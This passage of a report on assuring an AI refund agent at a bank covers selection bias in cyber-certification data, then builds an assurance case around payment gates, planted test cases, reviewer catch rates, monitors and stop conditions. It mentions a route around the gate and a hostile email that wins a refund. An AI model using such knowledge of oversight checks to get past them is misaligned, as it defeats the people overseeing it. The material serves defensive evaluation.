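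### Does certification prevent claims, or attract careful firms?

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate shows how hard it is to infer a cause from such figures. It covers five basic controls, including firewalls, access control and prompt updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites insurance data for 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, a minister put the reduction at 92% and said the government could now prove that the scheme works.

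Neither figure proves that the controls reduce risk, because organisations choose whether to apply for certification. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, which is fewer than 1%. They may already have been unusually careful. Most of the certified organisations that Pye Tait Consulting surveyed thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway.

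Selection alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless firms 5%, and that the certificate does nothing. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, the two groups' claim rates are

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%.

Certified firms make 67% fewer claims, and the certificate has prevented none of them.

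Data on individual controls show signs of this effect. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore encrypted files, so the likely explanation is that better-run firms had both the authentication and the means to recover. Marsh McLennan found that firms which rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to suffer one. This may have a similar cause, although rehearsals could also lead staff to fix weaknesses.

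Selection can also make controls look harmful in a simple comparison. Banks invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals want what they hold, and some firms buy controls only after a breach. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studies this by comparing changes at firms that suffered ransomware attacks with changes over the same years at similar firms that did not. The same method could help assess certificates. If claims fell faster at newly certified firms than at similar firms that stayed uncertified, carefulness that the certified firms had all along could not explain the difference.

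Surveys of certified organisations do not establish whether the controls reduce risk. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 82% of the scheme's users were confident that its controls protected them against common threats, but organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident in their own security. Among users who relied on the scheme to manage supplier risk, 8% had noticed fewer incidents and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

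None of this gives a bank a percentage it can apply to an agent. The old studies mostly measure break-ins, but the refund agent can lose money without a break-in if a program reads an out-of-date fee schedule. Many also relied on scans of systems visible from the internet, which would not show an approval limit or a policy gate. The advice to check how fully a control works, rather than whether the organisation has one, should still apply, because partial coverage fails for the same reason in both settings.

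Insurers may eventually collect better data, but they have little so far. *Gallagher Re*, an article about the reinsurance broker's survey, reports that one in five insurance professionals had a client with an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Because the survey counted professionals, it gives no loss rate per agent. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the risk is hard to price because audit trails are thin and agents behave unpredictably. Good logs might therefore make agents easier to insure, even if they don't prevent losses.

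### Putting the evidence into an assurance case

By this stage the bank has audit samples, attack rates, planted cases and loss figures, which measure slightly different things. An assurance case is a written argument that connects such evidence to a specific claim about a system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which discusses assurance cases for robots, recommends stating exactly which versions, tasks and conditions the claim covers, and which changes would require a new evaluation. "The refund agent is safe" is too vague to test, but the bank could test a claim about one version of the agent, with a named model and set of gate rules, handling disputed card fees of up to £200.

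Each part of the claim should come with its evidence and the best reason to doubt it.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Response if the doubt proves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds cannot exceed £10,000 a day | Direct tests of the cap with many copies of the agent running | Another payment route may avoid the gate | Stop all payments |
| Reviewers catch at least 75% of bad refunds | 54 of 60 planted cases caught; interval 80% to 95% | Reviewers may recognise planted cases | Send all refunds above £100 to clerks who investigate from scratch |
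| The gate refuses fewer than 5% of valid refunds | 6 of 300 test refunds refused; interval 0.9% to 4.3% | Real complaints may be messier than test ones | Recheck refusals and pay what the bank owes |
| The agent does not turn away customers whom the bank owes | None yet | An out-of-date fee schedule leaves no refund call to check | Have clerks decide every refusal until there is evidence |

The last row is included because a gap is easy to overlook. Huang proposes a ledger that sorts each requirement into one of three states: established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. A gate that every call must pass through can establish that the agent never pays the wrong card, whereas a test result establishes something only about the cases tested. If a bank averaged these into a single score, it could no longer see the difference between them.

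The case should also show which pieces of evidence depend on each other. In Huang's analysis, an early-warning monitor and the benchmark's scoring flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with 93 expected by chance. Huang counts the two as one piece of evidence despite this overlap, because the monitor was trained on the benchmark's labels. The bank would make the same mistake if it cited a red-team report and an audit as independent evidence when both relied on one faulty list of the agent's permissions.

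People who want to launch a system have a reason to dismiss doubts about it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each doubt with its rationale, assumptions and potential impact, along with the reasons for dismissing it if someone does. If the project team decides that no other payment route exists, for example, the card should record who searched for one and where. A reviewer can then reopen the question when a supplier adds a new tool.

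The bank should decide before launch which findings would stop the agent, because waiting customers and the need to defend a budget will make stopping harder afterwards. The strongest reason to stop is a finding that undermines the rest of the evidence. If the payment system shows a single refund, even for £12, with no matching decision by the gate, there is a route around the gate. The gate's test results then no longer describe the whole system, and payments should stop until staff find the route. The same applies if a drill shows that nobody on duty can switch the agent off, since every estimate of loss assumes that someone will.

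If one hostile email wins a £40 refund, the loss is within the cap, and the bank can add the attack to its tests and keep the agent running. The bank has reason to restrict the agent if reviewers' catch rate drops or the provider replaces the model without notice. The agent can then go back to drafting refunds for clerks to send while the bank repeats the tests. The bank should also stop expanding the agent's work if the top of the range for expected losses is above what the risk owner accepted, even if the middle of the range is below it.
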